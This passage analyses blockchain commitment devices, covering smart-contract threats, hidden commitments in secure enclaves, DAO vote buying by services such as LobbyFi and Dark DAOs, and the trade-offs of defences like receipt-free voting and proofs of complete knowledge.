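Leskelä expects simple automatic devices to suit destructive threats better than complex trade. This is partly true on a blockchain. A contract can check without help whether someone has met the demand "Pay me $300 by Friday", but it needs an oracle to confirm that the lunches arrived. However, a contract can also handle a swap of two tokens, and if a target's property is off the blockchain, the contract can do little except pay someone else to cause harm.

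Someone can use a contract to threaten one party by offering a bribe to another. Suppose a rival locks up $400 that will go to the lunch escrow's arbiter for ruling against the caterer, unless the caterer pays the rival $300 first. If the caterer thinks the arbiter is corrupt, paying $300 is cheaper than losing the $800. The rival then gets its $400 back, so a successful threat costs it nothing, just like a successful P + epsilon attack.

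However, Leskelä thinks threats are generally harder to commit to than cooperation, because many ways of proving an intention need effort from the other side, and a target has little reason to help prove that a threat is real. A public blockchain weakens this argument because the rival can publish the contract without the caterer's help, and the caterer's agent can read it within seconds.

The agent can still refuse to look, or look and refuse to pay. Refusing protects the caterer only if the rival expects it. In the example, the rival gains $300 if the caterer pays and loses $400 if it has to carry out the threat, so the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 4/7 (about 57%). The caterer could use attestation to show that its agent cannot pay such demands. But the caterer could still pay from another account, and if the rival has already committed itself, both sides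 lose. An agent that ignored every contract it had not asked for would also miss genuine offers.

Leskelä's argument is stronger for commitments hidden inside a TEE. The target has to check an attestation to know that the threat is real, and can refuse to check it. Criminals may want that secrecy, because the police can also see a threat on a public blockchain.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

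A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove how they voted. In such a system, a contract that pays for votes for B can't verify how anyone voted. But receipt-freeness is hard to combine with an oracle that rewards the majority, because a public payment of $10 to each winning voter proves how that voter voted. It would also stop an AI agent from proving to its principal that it voted as instructed, and stop token holders from checking how their delegates voted.

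Secrecy can also help a vote buyer. Large voters stopped blockful because they could see the bought votes in time to respond. Another contributor to *DAO Discussion* argues that LobbyFi has the most influence in elections where voters can split their votes among candidates and the ballots are hidden.

Receipt-free voting doesn't stop a Dark DAO, because the program casts the vote itself and the buyer needs no evidence from the voter. Mahimna Kelkar and co-authors developed the defence against this, a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that somebody has had unrestricted access to a key. That person could have copied the key, so no program can guarantee to a vote buyer that it alone controls the vote. One proof covers the key permanently. Austgen and colleagues expected people to be able to produce such proofs on their phones once blockchains could check the necessary signatures cheaply.

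This defence excludes anyone who has a good reason to keep a key where nobody can read it. An autonomous agent like TEE_HEE could not take part. A group could not hide its budget in such accounts either. *Liquefaction* gives the example of ConstitutionDAO, which raised its money in public and then failed to buy a copy of the US Constitution at auction. Proofs of complete knowledge also don't prevent open vote buying, where voters have their keys and vote as the buyer asks.

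Some members of Arbitrum's forum proposed limiting how many votes one voter can give a single candidate, for example to ten million, with the rest going to the voter's other choices. That limit would have halved LobbyFi's support for the oversight candidate. But it would also restrict large holders who sincerely prefer one candidate, and a buyer could avoid it by spreading tokens across several accounts.

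The remaining defence is for operators to refuse harmful contracts. Leskelä suggests that a system for verifying commitments could include a basic rule against extortion, which would benefit its users on average. According to Hacking Distributed in 2018, Intel was unlikely to license a Dark DAO to run on its TEEs. But the prototypes on Oasis Sapphire needed no special approval, because anyone can publish a contract there. LobbyFi screens proposals and can vote against those it considers harmful instead of selling the votes. Colebrander and Nave therefore thought LobbyFi was unlikely to sell votes on sensitive questions, but it later sold votes to blockful in the Security Council election.

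Letting operators refuse contracts that enforce bribes also gives them power over honest users, because they could reject legitimate contracts by mistake or for money. Many contributors to *DAO Discussion* opposed banning LobbyFi because they could at least see what it sold, and they expected a ban to push the trade into private deals.
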